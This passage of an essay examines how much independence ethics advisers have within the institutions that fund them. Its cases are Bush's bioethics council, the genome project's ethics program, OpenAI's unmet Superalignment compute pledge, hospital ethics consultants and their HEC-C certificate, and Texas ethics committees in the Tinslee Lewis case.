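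Blackburn and Rowley came to doubt this when they read drafts of the council's reports. One report, on using biotechnology to improve healthy people, quoted a researcher as saying that the real goal of aging research was to keep people alive forever. They asked the council to add quotations from more typical scientists, and it declined. They also objected that the report repeatedly linked longer life to lower fertility, although the scientific literature showed no necessary link. They thought a second report, on stem cells, obscured how much more scientists knew about embryonic cells than about most adult ones.

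On February 27, 2004, the White House ended the terms of Blackburn and William May, an ethicist who had also often disagreed with the administration. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics* (2004) reports that some 170 researchers signed a letter of protest. The new members were two political scientists and a surgeon. Zimmer wrote in *Bioethics of–and in–the Brain* (2004) that their earlier statements on abortion and stem cells matched the administration's position.

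In an article quoted in Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past*, Kass called the charge that Blackburn had lost her seat over her opinions "simply false". He told Zorich (2004), in *A Bush Bioethics Brawl*, that the council was "diverse by design". Some evidence supports him, since Rowley had made the same criticisms under her own name and kept her seat. But the choice of replacements makes it hard to believe that the change was purely routine.

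The White House did not have to prove its motive for the dismissals. A 1972 federal law requires advisory committees to have balanced membership, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the dismissals broke its spirit, "if not the letter". Unlike many company employees, Blackburn could publish her objections, and she did so in two scientific journals. She lost her influence over the council along with her seat, but she kept her university job and her income.

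### Federal bioethics in 2025 and 2026

Obama's commission held its last meeting in August 2016 and ended in January 2017, according to Bioethics Today's *Dear Mr. President*. Neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed another. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President’s Council on Bioethics* is one of several appeals for a new one.

In 2025 and 2026, the federal government's remaining bioethics capacity lay mainly in its rules on review boards and in departmental offices, such as the understaffed one that enforces those rules. These offices can deal with a badly run review board, but none is responsible for advising the president and Congress on a new technology that worries the public. Capron also thought that departmental advisory committees lacked the breadth and independence of a presidential commission.

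His proposed replacement would combine the stronger features of the old ones. Congress would create it and give it tasks, the president would appoint its members to staggered terms, and it would have no closing date. France's permanent national ethics committee, created in 1983, has outlasted several presidents and issued more than 120 reports. A permanent body is still there to ask a minister about last year's recommendation.

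### John Evans on why officials liked bioethicists

Kass also wanted Bush's council, unlike the others, to set out rival moral views in depth rather than hurry toward agreement. These included views on what medicine and a human life are for. The sociologist John Evans argues that earlier bioethicists had won their place in government by dropping such questions.

Evans made the argument in *Playing God?* (2002), a study of the debate over human genetic engineering. He collected books and articles on the subject from 1959 to 1995 and analyzed their citations to find the most influential authors in each period and the groups of authors who cited the same people. He then read the influential texts to study their forms of argument. In the early years, theologians and scientists openly disputed whether people should direct their own evolution and, if so, toward what ends. By the 1990s, bioethicists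 dominated the debate and mostly asked whether a given technique was consistent with a few accepted principles.

If parents wanted to choose their child's genes, for example, a theologian of the 1960s might have asked whether parents should design their children at all. A bioethicist of the 1990s would more likely have asked whether the procedure was safe, who had consented and whether poor families could get it. These are good questions, but all of them can have good answers without anyone having discussed whether the technique is worth wanting.

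Evans thinks government commissions drove much of this change. Unelected officials have to justify their decisions to people of many faiths and none, so they cannot easily cite a theory of human destiny. A short list of principles that everyone supposedly shares lets them present their decisions as applying common values. Casiraghi, summarizing Evans's later work, adds that the principles fitted American law and simplified decisions for hospital bureaucracies. In the terms of Andrew Abbott, a sociologist who studied how occupations compete for work, bioethicists won jurisdiction from theologians because officials found their principles easier to use.

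Carl Elliott, who works in the field, reached a similar conclusion in the London Review of Books in 2002. He thought professional bioethicists were new more because of the bureaucratic authority institutions gave them than because of anything they claimed to know.

One of several good replies to Evans is that the commissions did not really reason from principles. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the National Commission, recalled in 1981 that its members often agreed about particular cases while giving different reasons. Capron likewise describes the commissions as working upward from specific problems. Some members of his own commission at first believed that doctors must never withdraw life support, but changed their minds as they worked through other questions about dying patients. Changing their minds in this way seems more like arguing about ends than calculating.

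Defenders of the principles, including Beauchamp and his coauthor James Childress, also deny that applying them is like following a formula. The principles often conflict, and people have to decide what each one requires in a given case and which matters more. Liberals can add that officials in a country with many religions should avoid imposing one view of the good life, even if theologians lose influence as a result.

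Evans's method also has limits, because citations show whom scholars read, not necessarily whom officials listened to, and genetic engineering may have been an unusual case. Still, his account explains why this style of ethics in particular spread through government, which the replies do not. Bush's council, the one commission that deliberately reopened the question of ends, is a discouraging test of the alternative. Its reports on human enhancement and stem cells recommended no laws or policies, so agencies had nothing to adopt or reject.

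### A fixed share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project gave bioethicists a reliable budget, which commissions rarely had. The project, an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, began in 1990, and the NIH and the Department of Energy ran the American part. James Watson, who first led the NIH effort, announced in 1988 that some of the money would go to ethics. The share started at about 3% and rose to 5% at the NIH. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum there, so the funding no longer depended on who led the NIH effort.

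The program, usually called ELSI, covered the project's ethical, legal and social implications. It paid for university research, conferences and teaching materials. Grant holders studied how insurers and employers used genetic information, how clinics should offer tests for diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and what patients understood when they agreed to a test. The program was probably the largest source of money bioethics had ever had.

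This money gave grant holders no say over the sequencing itself. To study a project's "implications" is more or less to assume that it will go ahead, which is close to Evans's complaint. A grant holder could publish a paper arguing that the project was a mistake, but the laboratories would carry on, and she might need the same agency to approve her next grant.

The law protected the program's 5% share of the genome budget but not its advisers' freedom to speak publicly, as a dispute in the mid-1990s showed. A working group of outside experts advised the two agencies on policy but relied on them for staff and money. The group wanted to publish a criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that discussed genes as a possible cause of differences in intelligence between races. Members complained that agency officials held it up. Lori Andrews, the lawyer who chaired the group, resigned in 1996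 over its lack of independence and resources. The agencies commissioned a review and then replaced the group with bodies that had narrower tasks.

The program's best claim to have changed the law concerns genetic discrimination. A woman who learns she carries a gene for breast cancer may fear that her insurer will raise her premiums or her employer will fire her. In 1993 a task force of the working group recommended that health coverage not depend on genetic information, and in 1995 the working group helped write detailed proposals for legislators. Clinton barred genetic discrimination in federal employment in 2000. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 extended the ban to health insurers and most other employers, but not to life, disability or long-term care insurers.

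ELSI deserves some of the credit for the Act, since its researchers and advisers had spent years documenting the problem and drafting remedies. But patient groups also lobbied for it, as did the leaders of the genome project, who worried that fear would keep people from joining genetic studies. The ethicists succeeded, after a thirteen-year campaign in Congress, on a question where the scientists agreed with them. There is no comparable case in which the program stopped something the project's leaders wanted to do.

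### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023), the company promised to spend "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" on this problem over four years, which looked far more generous than the genome project's promise. Compute is the processing power of the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and safety researchers need it for experiments on large models.

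OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded. The genome project's ethics program received a share of each year's budget, so its money grew with the project. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by one date. If that was 100 units, the promise would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI later used 1,000 units a year, the safety work would get half of one percent. The announcement also said that "many teams" would contribute, which left it unclear whose work would count.

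The team did not receive even the smaller amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got anything close to 20%. The company set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One of the six said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the share, which might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

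When Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, OpenAI had just disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after founding it. That makes it hard to accept the last reading, on which OpenAI had not yet broken its promise. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned and written that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The other, OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Several of Kahn's sources said the shortage then grew worse because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

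The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But its share of chips depended on the goodwill of executives who also wanted them for products. Watson's promise had begun similarly, as a public statement by the head of a project, but it survived his departure because Congress wrote it into law and the agency paid it out as grants that outsiders could count. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company divided its chips, and no authority required it to keep its promise.

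In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This does not fulfill the earlier 20% promise, because the monitoring watches models for dangerous behavior, whereas the Superalignment team wanted chips to research how to build models that people could control.

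## Hospital ethics consultants and their certificate

Unlike government commissioners and the genome project's grant holders, hospital ethics consultants have had their own certificate, the HEC-C, since 2018. Like safety researchers at a lab, they usually work for the institution whose decisions they advise on, so the HEC-C is a good test of whether a credential gives such employees more authority.

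Suppose an intensive care doctor thinks the machine doing the work of a patient's heart and lungs is no longer helping the patient. The patient cannot speak for himself, and his daughter insists on continuing, so the doctor asks for an ethics consultation. *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (Tarzian and Wocial, 2015) discusses a similar case. It adds that if the hospital receives a fixed sum for the patient's care, stopping the machine would save money for the hospital, which also pays the consultant.

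### What a consultant does

ASBH calls the standard method "ethics facilitation". Under the 2024 draft of its latest standards, the consultant reads the patient's record, talks to the people involved, explains the relevant law and hospital policy, and tries to help everyone agree on a plan. For example, the consultant may find that a patient's daughter has not understood how poor his chances are, or that his doctor does not know he once asked for every possible treatment.

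Consultants mostly recommend steps, such as another family meeting or an assessment of whether the patient can make decisions. They should advise against an unethical plan, but when several plans are acceptable they should be wary of pushing one. If people still disagree, the consultant asks who has the right to decide. A competent patient can refuse any treatment, and a surrogate such as the daughter generally decides for a patient who is not competent. Doctors decide which treatments are medically appropriate, administrators may decide what the hospital offers, and a court is the last resort. Consultants generally have only advisory authority, except in Texas, where some hospital committees have binding power.

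Each institution also shapes the role to its own needs, so one hospital's ethics consultation can look like another's family care conference, according to BMJ's *Healthcare Ethics Consultants’ Place in the World of Health Care ‘Professionals’* (2016).

### The accreditor's requirement

US hospitals set up ethics committees partly to meet an accreditation requirement. In 1992 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, required them to have a "mechanism to consider ethical issues in patient care". Most responded by creating a committee, according to *The Joint Commission’s Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023). The requirement did not specify who should sit on the committee, what its members should know or whether anyone had to listen to them.

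The accreditor's inspectors rarely tried to find out. Cynthia Barnard, a quality executive at Northwestern Memorial HealthCare, recalled that in thirty years of inspections they usually did not mention ethics. Occasionally they checked that the hospital had an ethics process and that staff and patients could use it. Nobody ever asked her how the people who gave the advice were trained. By contrast, a hospital whose heart unit misses federal quality measures can lose payment, as the bioethicist Thomas Cunningham points out in Relias Media's *Lack of Metrics, Specificity, and Regulations Concern Some Ethics Services*.

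In February 2023 the Joint Commission dropped the requirement. Ethicists protested in The Hastings Center's *Where is Clinical Ethics in the Revised Hospital Accreditation Standards?* that this had been the commission's only standard for clinical ethics services, and that it had removed it just after a pandemic. The commission restored the one-sentence requirement that August in slightly different words. It told hospitals in its notice, *Requirement for addressing ethical issues*, that the change brought no "new expectations for compliance", so inspectors had no more reason than before to ask who was giving the advice.

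There are practical reasons for a vague standard. Inspectors visit about once every three years and have hundreds of standards to check, and hospitals press the accreditor to add only those supported by evidence. Many hospitals also can't afford a full-time ethicist, and Barnard thought there were too few qualified ethicists for every hospital to have one.

### Who gives the advice

Ellen Fox, a physician, led two national surveys of ethics consultation in hospitals. She and her colleagues estimated from the first, conducted in 1999 and 2000, that 29,000 people spent 314,000 hours a year on 36,000 consultations, or about 11 hours per person. Only 5% of these practitioners had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics (Fox, 2016, *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*).

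For the second survey, Fox's team randomly sampled 600 general hospitals and questioned the person at each who knew most about its ethics service. Estimated consultations had risen by 94%, to 68,000 a year. Almost all the growth was in large hospitals, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021). The median hospital still handled three cases a year. Practitioners had no more education in the subject than before, and the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics service had fallen from 28.0% to 19.1%.

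Access to ethics consultations has improved since the Johns Hopkins case of 1969, when the physician decided whether to seek advice. By the second survey, everyone involved in a case, including nurses, could ask for a consultation, and very few hospitals required permission from the doctor or the patient. Consultants still see only the cases that somebody brings to them.

Hospitals vary widely around the national averages. A large teaching hospital may have several paid bioethicists and 300 consultations a year. More than half of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and at these hospitals a doctor, nurse or chaplain often gives ethics advice on top of another job. In 2016 Fox warned that the academics designing standards knew large teaching hospitals much better than small hospitals.

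### From opposing certification to offering it

ASBH's 1998 report, *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, listed the knowledge and skills a consultant needed, but the society at first opposed making consultation a profession, largely because consultants came from so many fields (Yarmolinsky, 2016, *Ethics for Ethicists?*). A lawyer, a nurse and a philosopher may each notice something different about a case, and requiring them all to take the same training might reduce those differences.

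ASBH changed its position over the next decade. Fox's first survey, published in 2007, alarmed many bioethicists by showing how little training most consultants had. ASBH supported professional standards for consultants in the second edition of its competencies, published in 2011.

ASBH then had to decide how to check whether consultants met its standards. Some people wanted each hospital to approve its own consultants, as it does its surgeons, while others wanted an outside body to accredit whole ethics services. ASBH ran a pilot in which reviewers judged consultants from portfolios, and another group proposed a written exam. The society's leaders were still debating certification in 2016, but a year later they had a certification commission, which chose the exam. A portfolio probably shows more about how someone practices, but experts have to read each one and agree about it. Multiple-choice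 questions are cheaper to mark, and every candidate is marked by the same standard.

ASBH had meanwhile adopted a code of ethics in January 2014. Tarzian and Wocial describe how a committee drafted it and then surveyed people in the field twice. The code gives consultants seven duties: to be competent, preserve their integrity, manage conflicts of interest, protect confidentiality, contribute to the field, communicate responsibly and promote just health care in their consultations. The last duty caused the most disagreement, because some respondents would not endorse a code that included it and others would not endorse one without it. The committee compromised by limiting the duty to fairness within a consultation, so consultants need not campaign against an unjust health system.

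Yarmolinsky's main complaint was that ASBH had not explained how anyone would enforce the code. She expected certification to supply penalties for unprofessional behavior.

### What the HEC-C requires

A candidate for the HEC-C needs a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years. For the 2021 exam, ASBH members paid $450 and others $650, according to the society's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020). Candidates had three hours to answer 110 multiple-choice questions, including ten unscored trial questions. Anyone who failed could retake the exam as often as they liked.

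To decide what to put on the exam, the certification commission interviewed, surveyed and observed consultants, then drew up a list of their tasks and 63 statements of what they need to know. Every exam question has to match something on the list. Gathering the facts and identifying the ethical question make up 32% of the exam, and analyzing that question makes up 28%. The rest covers running a consultation and evaluating it afterward.

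A panel of experts set the pass mark by imagining a candidate who was only just competent. For each question, they estimated this person's chance of answering correctly. If those chances averaged 70% over 100 questions, for example, the pass mark would be 70, before an adjustment for measurement error. This method is common and sensible, but it depends on the experts having a similar idea of bare competence.

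The certificate lasts five years. To renew it, holders must show that they have kept practicing, pass the exam again, or both. The commission can revoke it if someone lies on an application or misuses the title. But the handbook's grounds for revocation do not include bad advice or a breach of ASBH's own code, so the penalties Yarmolinsky expected were missing. Under these rules, an ethics consultant who bullied grieving families could have kept the certificate, whereas a doctor who endangers patients can lose a license.

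Most people who do this work could not meet the HEC-C's 400-hour requirement. Someone who handled every case at the median hospital would see twelve in four years, and each would have to take more than 33 hours to reach 400, unless she had other clinical ethics work to count. According to Policywise's *What makes a ‘good’ clinical ethicist?*, the program justified the number with a survey in which the average clinical ethicist spent about 100 hours a year on clinical ethics. That is about nine times the average in Fox's first survey. The averages presumably differ in part because the surveys counted different people, since most nurses who sit on an ethics committee would not call themselves clinical ethicists.

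### Who has earned it, and what they got

Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reports that 225 people applied in the program's early days and 209 earned the certificate. By June 2023 the total was 779, or about 3% of the more than 27,000 consultants in the country, according to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*. The public directory listed 1,010 people on August 2, 2026, but holders choose whether to appear in it, so the true number may be higher. Certified consultants probably handle more than their share of cases because they tend to work in busy hospitals, but those hospitals were also the most likely to have trained ethicists before the exam existed.

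The rewards have been modest for most holders. In late 2022, ASBH's task force surveyed 134 of them. About half said their employer had paid some or all of the fees, and 10% had received a raise, a promotion or both.

The certificate may matter more for creating jobs. Some hospitals now advertise for ethicists with "HEC-C preferred". Chris Feudtner, who chaired the certification commission, said some health systems cannot post a position unless a credential exists for it, and that some were now hiring ethics consultants for the first time. A consultant in a paid ethics post has time to sit with a family and return the next day, while a surgeon who does ethics between operations may not. Feudtner hoped hospitals would eventually feel obliged to staff ethics like any other service, though consultants would still only give advice.

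### A certificate one letter away

In *One Letter Apart*, published in August 2026, Fox described the HCEC-C, a credential she at first took for a typo. The American Institute of Health Care Professionals, a private provider of continuing education, offers it. According to the provider's *Health Care Ethics Consulting Certification Information*, candidates take five online courses, each with an open-book final exam. They need no initial practice hours. Fox could find no independent body that had accredited the program, while the HEC-C has had such accreditation. She holds the HEC-C herself and so has a stake in the comparison, but she took the differences from what each organization had published.

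A patient's daughter could not be expected to know the difference between the two sets of initials on a badge. If she thought someone was posing as a doctor, she could complain to the state medical board, but ethics consultants have no such board. ASBH owns trademarks on its certificate's name and initials, but trademark law does not stop every similar name, and lawsuits are slow and expensive.

Hospitals have to sort out the confusion themselves by listing the certificates they accept, as they already do for CPR. Candidates also seem to have noticed the difference. The HCEC-C's public directory listed one name on the day the HEC-C's listed 1,010. The confusion has probably done little harm so far, but only because few people wanted the easier certificate.

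States could prevent it by licensing ethics consultants, but they have not, probably for three reasons. A licensing law has to define what only license holders may do, and much of a consultation is talking to people about a painful choice, which doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains do every day. There was also no accredited course of study for a state to require when Tarzian and Wocial wrote. Finally, a small hospital with three cases a year would have to pay for a licensed consultant or stop offering the service.

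### Whether consultation helps patients

The best-known test of ethics consultation is a randomized trial that the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. In the intensive care units of seven US hospitals, they found 551 patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. They offered an ethics consultation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and the other patients received usual care.

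Death rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. Among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there, about a day and a half less in intensive care, and less time on ventilators. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who had been through a consultation, 87% thought it had helped.

Consultation apparently spared some dying people a few days of treatment that could not save them, without causing more deaths. The evidence is good by the field's standards, but it comes from comparing only the patients who died, which is weaker than comparing everyone the researchers had randomized. The trial ended long before the HEC-C existed, so it cannot show whether certified consultants do better than uncertified ones.

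Later studies are mostly favorable but hard to combine. *Klinische Ethikberatung* (Masel, Faihs and colleagues, 2025), a review for Austrian hospitals, reports that in American studies 86% to 97% of participants found consultations helpful, and hospital staff carried out between 89.7% and 100% of the recommendations. These numbers surely reflect the consultants' influence in part. But staff would also carry out most recommendations from a consultant who tries to find a plan everyone can accept, or from one who has learned not to recommend what the head of surgery would refuse.

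Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, searched more than 56,000 records and found 48 studies that met their criteria. Those studies covered different kinds of consultation, measured different outcomes and seldom used validated tools, partly because people disagree about what a good result would be. A shorter stay in intensive care saves the hospital money and may suit a patient who wanted to die at home, but it is a failure for a patient who wanted to live as long as possible. Bell and colleagues suggest judging a consultation partly by whether the outcome fits the patient's lasting values, which is a better measure but much harder to collect.

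### Knowledge, character and moral expertise

Trevor Bibler, who teaches medical ethics at Baylor College of Medicine, wrote in Policywise that a poor communicator with no empathy could pass the HEC-C exam. He also knew experts who refused to take it. He worried that an administrator would see the initials and assume the holder was good at the job, although the exam mainly tests knowledge.

Bibler supported the program anyway and had signed up for the exam, hoping that the commission would later find a way to assess practice. There is a good case for testing knowledge first. Tarzian and Wocial note that it is hard to judge objectively whether a consultant lacked patience or humility in a particular meeting, but fairly easy to tell whether she knew the rules on surrogates. A consultant who does not know who may decide for an unconscious patient will give bad advice even if she is kind. ASBH's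 web page *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* describes the certificate as "affirming basic competence", which is about as much as a multiple-choice exam can support.

Other critics doubt that anyone can be an expert in ethics. A kidney specialist can show that her predictions come true more often than a layperson's, but nobody can check a moral judgment that way. Tristram Engelhardt, who had fought to keep ASBH from taking moral positions, argued that people in modern societies disagree too deeply about morality for an association of bioethicists to speak for them. In his view, consultants apply the ethics that law and public policy have made official, which makes them something like lawyers.

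Defenders of consultation reply that facilitation does not require a consultant to know what is right. She needs to know the law, the hospital's policies, the arguments others have made about similar cases, and how to run a difficult meeting. Then she leaves the decision to the people entitled to make it.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. Tarzian and Wocial insist that agreement alone does not make a plan acceptable, since a doctor and a family could agree to ignore what the patient wants. The consultant needs some standard for rejecting a plan that the others have agreed on. ASBH points her to law, professional codes, hospital policy and, in a religious hospital, its doctrine. Engelhardt could fairly say that this proves his point, because the same patient might get different advice in a Catholic hospital than in a public one.

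A more practical worry, which ASBH acknowledges in its code, is that a consultant may be reluctant to disagree with someone powerful at the hospital that employs her. Tarzian and Wocial deny that being paid by the hospital is in itself a conflict of interest. In the case of the heart-lung machine, they would be more suspicious of a consultant who recommended stopping the machine without hearing from the daughter or giving proper reasons. The consultant can also tell the daughter that she works for the hospital, or hand the case to a colleague. An outside consultant would know less about the ward and would still depend on someone for pay, as bioethicists who work for drug companies do.

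These are reasonable precautions, and they mainly help the family. Once the daughter knows the consultant is on the hospital's payroll, she can discount the advice, but telling her doesn't protect the consultant. Yarmolinsky calls the hospital's part in such conflicts the "elephant in the room" and thinks ASBH should press hospitals to change their policies.

### Robert Baker's defense

Before ASBH had finished its code, one critic called the delay a moral disaster for the field. The philosopher Robert Baker, who had proposed a code in 2005, thought this was impatient. The American Medical Association adopted a code in 1847 but struggled for decades to settle who could call himself a doctor. Baker argued that in both medicine and law, clear definitions came out of the long process of becoming a profession, so critics should not have demanded a perfect definition of ethics consultation before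 ASBH could go any further.

Baker was right about the pace. ASBH went from opposing certification to offering it in twenty years, which is quick by medicine's standards. But his comparison with medicine is less encouraging about the outcome. Doctors gained licenses, and in the nineteenth century most of them treated paying patients outside hospitals, so they could build a profession without a hospital's permission. Ethics consultants can practice only in hospitals. In another fifty years, they might have a harder exam and a longer code but no more power over the institutions that employ them.

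### When the hospital ignores its consultant

If the consultant in the intensive care case concludes that the daughter is right about what her father wanted, the hospital might still decide to stop the machine. The consultant can record her reasoning in the patient's chart and take the matter to the ethics committee or a senior administrator, but she cannot order anyone to keep the machine running. The daughter can go to court, where the consultant's note might help her.

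The consultant can also refuse to endorse the decision. Under ASBH's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014), she must not give a "stamp of approval" to practices she believes violate agreed ethical standards. This rule gives her a respectable reason to say no to her employer, but it is less useful when people dispute the standards. *Clinical Ethics and Professional Integrity* (2023) urges ASBH to clear up questions the rule leaves open.

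The consultant has few options outside the hospital. She may have to share confidential information with outsiders, such as the police or an agency that protects vulnerable adults, to protect someone's life or prevent serious harm, but she should disclose as little as possible. Tarzian and Wocial add that she needs permission from those involved to comment publicly on one of her own cases. If she notices a pattern of unfair treatment, ASBH asks her to raise it, when possible, with people who can fix it, who in most hospitals are executives.

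The code has no clause on retaliation. It could not stop a hospital from punishing a consultant, because it binds consultants and not their employers. But ASBH also did not offer to investigate such cases or support the consultant. ASBH advises consultants to negotiate terms of service that minimize conflicts, which is easier for a department head than for someone in her first job. Canadian bioethicists had drafted a code with a duty to seek proper working conditions for one another, but had not adopted it by 2015. Whether or not a consultant is certified, whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports fraud or danger to patients, as they would a nurse.

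If the hospital dismisses her, it can hire another certified consultant or give the work to a doctor with no training in ethics. Either choice would meet the requirement that the Joint Commission restored in 2023, since it calls only for a process.

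## Texas hospital ethics committees with legal power

In Texas, the intensive care doctor and the patient's daughter would take their dispute to a hospital ethics committee whose decision has legal force. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999, the doctor may turn off the heart-lung machine over the daughter's objection if the committee agrees with him and no other hospital takes the patient within a fixed time. State law then protects him from lawsuits and prosecution.

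Texas health care providers had wanted a way to settle such disputes through dialogue and, where possible, out of court, according to *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* (2006). George W. Bush signed the Act as governor. *Medical futility in Texas*, a talk by someone who had served on five hospital ethics committees, describes the Act's combination of a deadline, compulsory committee review and legal immunity as unique in American law.

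### From the doctor's refusal to the end of treatment

The procedure starts when a doctor refuses to follow a patient's or family's treatment decision. The patient must have a terminal or an irreversible condition. An irreversible condition is one that doctors may be able to treat but not cure. It leaves the patient unable to care for herself or make her own decisions and would be fatal without life support, but it need not kill her soon.

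The hospital's ethics or medical committee then reviews the refusal. The doctor may not sit on the committee for that case, and the hospital must keep the patient alive in the meantime. Under the original Act, the family got at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, could attend it, and received a written explanation of the decision.

If the committee agreed that the treatment was "medically inappropriate", a term the Act did not define, the family had ten days to find another hospital. The doctor had to make a reasonable effort to help, but the patient paid for the move. After the tenth day the hospital could stop life support, though not pain relief. In 2023 the legislature lengthened the notice period to seven days and the search period to 25, so a family now has at least 32 days from the first notice instead of 12.

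The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive* protects doctors and hospitals that follow these steps from civil suits, criminal charges and discipline by their licensing boards. A family can ask a judge for more time, but the judge may grant it only if another hospital or doctor will probably be found. The Act does not let the judge consider whether the committee was right.

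The committee also has some power over the doctor. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops (2020), which defends the Act, notes that a doctor who withholds treatment when the committee disagrees faces civil and criminal liability. In practice this is close to the veto that a research review board has over a study, because few doctors would stop life support without legal immunity.

### Tinslee Lewis

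Tinslee Lewis was born prematurely in February 2019 with a heart so enlarged that it filled 90% of her chest. Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth admitted her the same day, and its surgeons operated on her several times over the next months. Justice Wade Birdwell wrote in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center* (2020) that she needed a ventilator all the time after a severe crisis that July, and that doctors kept her deeply sedated. Even a diaper change could make her oxygen level collapse. Some nurses chose shifts when they would not have to care for her.

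Tinslee's doctors concluded that more surgery would not help her and that continuing treatment was cruel. Her mother did not accept that Tinslee was suffering in the way they described, and believed they had missed a solution. Children's hospitals in Boston and Houston reviewed her records, agreed that no further operation would help, and declined to take her.

On Friday, October 25, the chair of the ethics committee wrote to tell the mother that the committee would meet the following Wednesday. Twenty-two of its 25 members came, 19 of whom worked for the hospital. None had treated Tinslee, and one was the parent of a former patient. They heard from the doctor, the mother and the mother's father, asked all three to leave, deliberated for 30 to 45 minutes, and voted unanimously for the doctor. The next evening a nurse supervisor delivered a letter guaranteeing life support only until November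 10.

The mother sued on the last day, and a judge temporarily ordered the hospital to keep treating Tinslee. The trial court refused a longer order on January 2, 2020, but an appeals court reversed that decision on July 24 by two votes to one. The Texas Supreme Court declined to take the case in October, and the U.S. Supreme Court also declined on January 11, 2021, according to its docket for *Cook Children's Medical Center v. T. L* (2020).

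Tinslee went home on April 7, 2022, with a portable ventilator and round-the-clock nursing, according to the Associated Press' *Tinslee Lewis, at center of life support battle, leaves Fort Worth hospital*. Before the trial court ruled, her doctor had testified that she would probably not live another six months, even on life support. A spokeswoman for Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that supported the family, said a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck) had helped her improve enough to leave.

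So the doctors were badly wrong about how long she could live, and the law would have let them act on that forecast in November 2019. Her survival doesn't settle whether she suffered in the hospital, the other question in dispute. It also doesn't show that the committee voted as it did because its members worked for Cook Children's. The doctors in Boston and Houston, who didn't work there, saw no surgical option either, so a panel of outsiders might well have reached the same decision on the same evidence.

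### Two business days to prepare

The appeals court objected mainly to how little chance the mother had to present different evidence. It first had to decide whether the constitutional guarantee of due process (fair procedure before someone loses life or liberty) applied, since it binds governments and Cook Children's is a private hospital. The majority reasoned that overruling a parent's medical decision and defining the lawful ways to die are state powers, and that because Texas had given them to the hospital, the hospital had to use them as fairly as the state would.

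Birdwell then compared the mother's chance to be heard with what she needed to contest a medical judgment, which was another specialist's opinion. The mother had two business days and part of a third to get one. In one survey that Birdwell cites, the average wait for a new patient to see a cardiologist was at least twelve days in both Dallas and Houston. The committee had no practice of letting outside medical experts attend. Its chair testified that nobody told the mother before the formal notice arrived that the committee would make the final decision. No written standard governed that decision. The chair said members weighed the burdens and benefits for the patient.

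Doctors get much stronger procedural protections when their own interests are at stake. If the hospital had wanted to discipline Tinslee's doctor over the same treatment decision, the doctor could have had at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, a lawyer, the right to cross-examine witnesses, and a panel that included no direct economic competitors.

Justice Lee Gabriel, dissenting in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, thought the majority had treated a private medical judgment as an act of government because the stakes were so high. Texas had written a procedure for doctors who wanted immunity, but it had not told them what to conclude about any patient. This is a serious objection to the ruling but not a defense of the procedure, and Gabriel expressly took no position on whether the mother had been treated fairly. Gabriel also stressed that the court was ruling only on a temporary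 order. The higher courts declined the case, which left that order in place without settling whether the Act was constitutional.

The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope (2016), in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, called the Act a commendable attempt to balance efficiency with fairness, but "far more efficient than it is fair." Hospitals choose the committee members, and the Act does not require any of them to have training or a certificate in ethics. Requiring the HEC-C might have improved their knowledge, but the 19 employees would still have worked for the hospital. The committee's records are confidential and courts cannot subpoena them, so an outsider would find it hard to check whether a committee always sides with its hospital. Members are also immune from damages if they act without malice and reasonably believe the facts support their actions.

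### How often committees side with doctors

The figures are old and incomplete. A questionnaire about hospitals' first years under the Act went to 409 Texas hospitals in 2004, and 197 returned usable answers. Only 58 of those had used the procedure, and 40 could give consistent numbers. Their committees had reviewed 256 cases and agreed with the doctor in 178 of them, or 70%. In the other 78 they disagreed or perhaps never reached a decision, so these committees were probably not approving doctors' decisions automatically. But hospitals were reporting on themselves, and more than half gave no usable answers.

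Pope (2010) gives figures on what happened after a committee sided with the doctor, covering five years at eleven hospitals and two years at five others. Of an estimated 974 ethics consultations about futile treatment, 65 led to a letter starting the ten-day period.

| After the ten-day letter | Patients |
|---|---|
| Hospital withdrew the disputed treatment | 27 |
| Patient died during the ten days | 22 |
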